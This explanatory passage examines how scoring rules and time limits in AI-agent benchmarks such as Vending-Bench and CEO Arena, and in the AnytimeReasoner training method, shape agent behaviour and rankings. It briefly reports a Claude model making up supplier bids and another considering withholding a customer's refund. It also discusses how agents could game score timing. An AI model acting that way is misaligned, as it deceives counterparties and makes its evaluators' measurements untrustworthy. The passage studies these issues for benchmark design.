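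Counting unsold stock in the score works much like bootstrapping at a time-out, since the stock's value substitutes for sales that would have come later. But valuing stock too generously can hide poor management. In the run with the highest net worth in the original Vending-Bench, the agent kept ordering new products when it could have restocked the machine from storage, and the score counted the growing stock at the full wholesale price.

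The choice of rule made a large difference in that study. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who did the task for five hours, but they had about the same amount of cash. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini ended with more cash than it started with, and it wasn't the run with the highest net worth.

The limit of 2,000 messages also created a timing incentive that a fixed end date would not. An agent that uses 10 messages a day gets 200 days of sales, while one that uses 20 gets 100. An agent could therefore gain by checking its stock less often, as long as the machine didn't run empty.

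In other cases, the scoring rule matters less. In *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026), eight language models ran competing companies in a shared market. Each company's score was its final cash plus the liquidation value of its stock, including paid orders not yet delivered, minus its starting value. GPT-6 Astra came first with an average gain of about $117,000, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with $98,000. Leaving stock out of all 216 company results did not change the order of the competitors. It can change the order only if the value of competitors' leftover stock differs by more than their scores do.

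Unpaid bills, like unsold goods, can make a run's success depend on what the benchmark counts. *Factory-simulator* (2026) describes a run in which a team of language-model agents ended with a positive profit but negative cash, while customers still owed it about 212,000 in the simulation's currency. The run succeeded if judged by profit but not if judged by cash. An agent that knew it would be judged on cash could improve its score by getting customers to pay sooner, even at a discount.

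### Do agents prepare for the end?

Rescoring final results under a different rule doesn't show how an agent would have acted if it had known about that rule. In Vending-Bench 2, an agent that planned well would stop reordering shortly before the end of the year and then sell off its remaining stock. No published report seems to describe agents doing this.

CEO Arena doesn't settle the question either. New stock takes 5 to 10 days to arrive, so an agent planning for the end would probably stop reordering a week or two before day 500. Yan and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra repeatedly trimmed its stock and unused capacity, but they interpret this as matching spending to demand, which makes sense at any point in a run. Even an agent that did run down its stock at the end might do so only because it knows the end date, without ever having trained on this kind of score.

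A researcher could test whether agents prepare for the end of a run by setting the end date to day 500 in some runs and day 600 in others, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the agents' orders in the weeks before day 500. Hiding the end date in some runs would show whether the agents were responding to it.

Other misbehaviour in the vending simulations doesn't show that an agent was responding to the deadline. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached a record average balance of $11,182 in a competitive version while making up bids from suppliers. Inventing bids could help an agent at any time of year. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described a Claude Fable model that considered withholding a refund. Refusing refunds would be most profitable near the end, when lost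 customers no longer affect the score, but the reason the model gave was that the customer was simulated. *AutoVend* (2026) points out that final results reveal little about why an agent did well or badly.

### When people overtake agents

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, found in 2024 that whether human experts or AI agents scored higher depended on how much time they had. It gave both the same seven machine learning research tasks, from its benchmark RE-Bench. With a total of two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the best agent.

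A two-hour test and an eight-hour test would therefore have ranked people and agents in opposite orders on the same tasks. Both rankings are valid, since an employer may need a quick result or a thorough one. The agents were from 2024, so the point at which people overtook them is weak evidence about newer models. Benchmarks should report scores at several time limits, as Machado and colleagues recommended for training on Atari.

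Backlund and Petersson designed Vending-Bench partly to find out whether agents struggle with long tasks even when each step is simple, and they often did. On average, o3-mini's net worth rose at first, then levelled off and fell as it stopped making sales but kept paying the daily fee. A shorter test would have made the model look better. Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain such failures, because Sonnet, for example, stopped selling an average of 51 days after its memory filled up.

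### Training on several time limits

Including a time limit in the training reward affects what a model learns. *Optimizing Anytime Reasoning via Budget Relative Policy Optimization* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called AnytimeReasoner. Reasoning models write out a long train of thought before they answer, and a busy online service may need to interrupt it. The method is meant to train a model that gives a good answer wherever its thinking stops.

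They let the model think for up to 8,000 tokens, then cut copies of its thinking at 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 tokens. At each cut, the model writes four short answers, and a program checks them. If rⱼ is the average score of the answers at cut j and Pⱼ is the weight on that cut, the return for the thinking is

P₁r₁ + P₂r₂ + P₃r₃ + P₄r₄

The weights add up to 1. The three weightings tested put all the weight on the last cut, increase it in proportion to length (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), or give each cut an equal 0.25. The table shows the return if the answer is wrong up to some point and right from then on.

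| First cut with a right answer | Last cut only | Increasing weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 tokens | 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 6,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 8,000 tokens | 1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

When all the weight is on the last cut, the model gains nothing by finding the answer early. The other two rules reward speed, and equal weights reward it most.

The extra checks also help with credit assignment, because each token gets credit only for rewards at later cuts. If the answer becomes right at 6,000 tokens, equal weights give the first 6,000 tokens a return of 0.5 and the last 2,000 a return of 0.25. The method then subtracts a baseline to reduce noise. Early in the thinking, the baseline is the average return from other attempts at the same problem. Later, it depends more on how well the same attempt was doing, so tokens written after the model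 has found the answer tend to get less credit.

Rewarding early answers could make the final answer worse. Suppose one model solves 40 per cent of problems by the first of four cuts and no more after that, while another solves none until the last cut and then solves 80 per cent. If the return is the average accuracy across the cuts, equally weighted, the first model scores higher, 0.4 against 0.2. Qi and colleagues prove that final accuracy is at least as high as the weighted average if the model always extracts the best answer from its thinking, but this doesn't stop training from favouring the first model.

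In their experiments, the loss was small. They used about 40,000 mathematics problems to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The table shows its average accuracy on five benchmarks, both at a limit of 8,000 tokens and averaged over 32 limits spaced 250 tokens apart. The version of GRPO used here does not divide by answer length.

| Training | Accuracy at 8,000 tokens | Average over 32 limits |
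|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| GRPO | 50.7% | 43.0% |
| AnytimeReasoner, last cut only | **52.7%** | 44.9% |
| AnytimeReasoner, increasing weights | 52.6% | 45.6% |
| AnytimeReasoner, equal weights | 52.5% | **46.0%** |

The last three rows show the timing incentive most clearly, because they differ only in how training weights the cuts when it rewards thinking. Weighting all cuts equally, rather than counting only the last one, raised the average over all limits by 1.1 points. It lowered final accuracy by 0.2 points, which is too small a difference to mean much. The model therefore improved on the measure that its reward favoured.

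More of the improvement over GRPO came from other changes. The version that rewarded thinking only at the last cut, but used the new baseline and practised writing answers at all four cuts, still beat GRPO by 1.9 points on average over all limits. A model may therefore do better under a short limit because it has learned to summarise unfinished work, without having learned to think faster.

In a separate test, adding rewards at the earlier cuts to GRPO did shorten the model's thinking, with the training of the short answers left unchanged. The model also became more accurate, both at the last cut and on average over the four. Subtracting a length penalty also shortened its thinking, but made the model less accurate and its training less stable.

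On a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, AnytimeReasoner improved accuracy averaged over the limits by up to about 5 points during training, but final accuracy varied too much for a clear comparison. The model wasn't given the stopping point of its thinking in advance, so it couldn't delay its effort until the end, as the hopping robot did when its input included the time.
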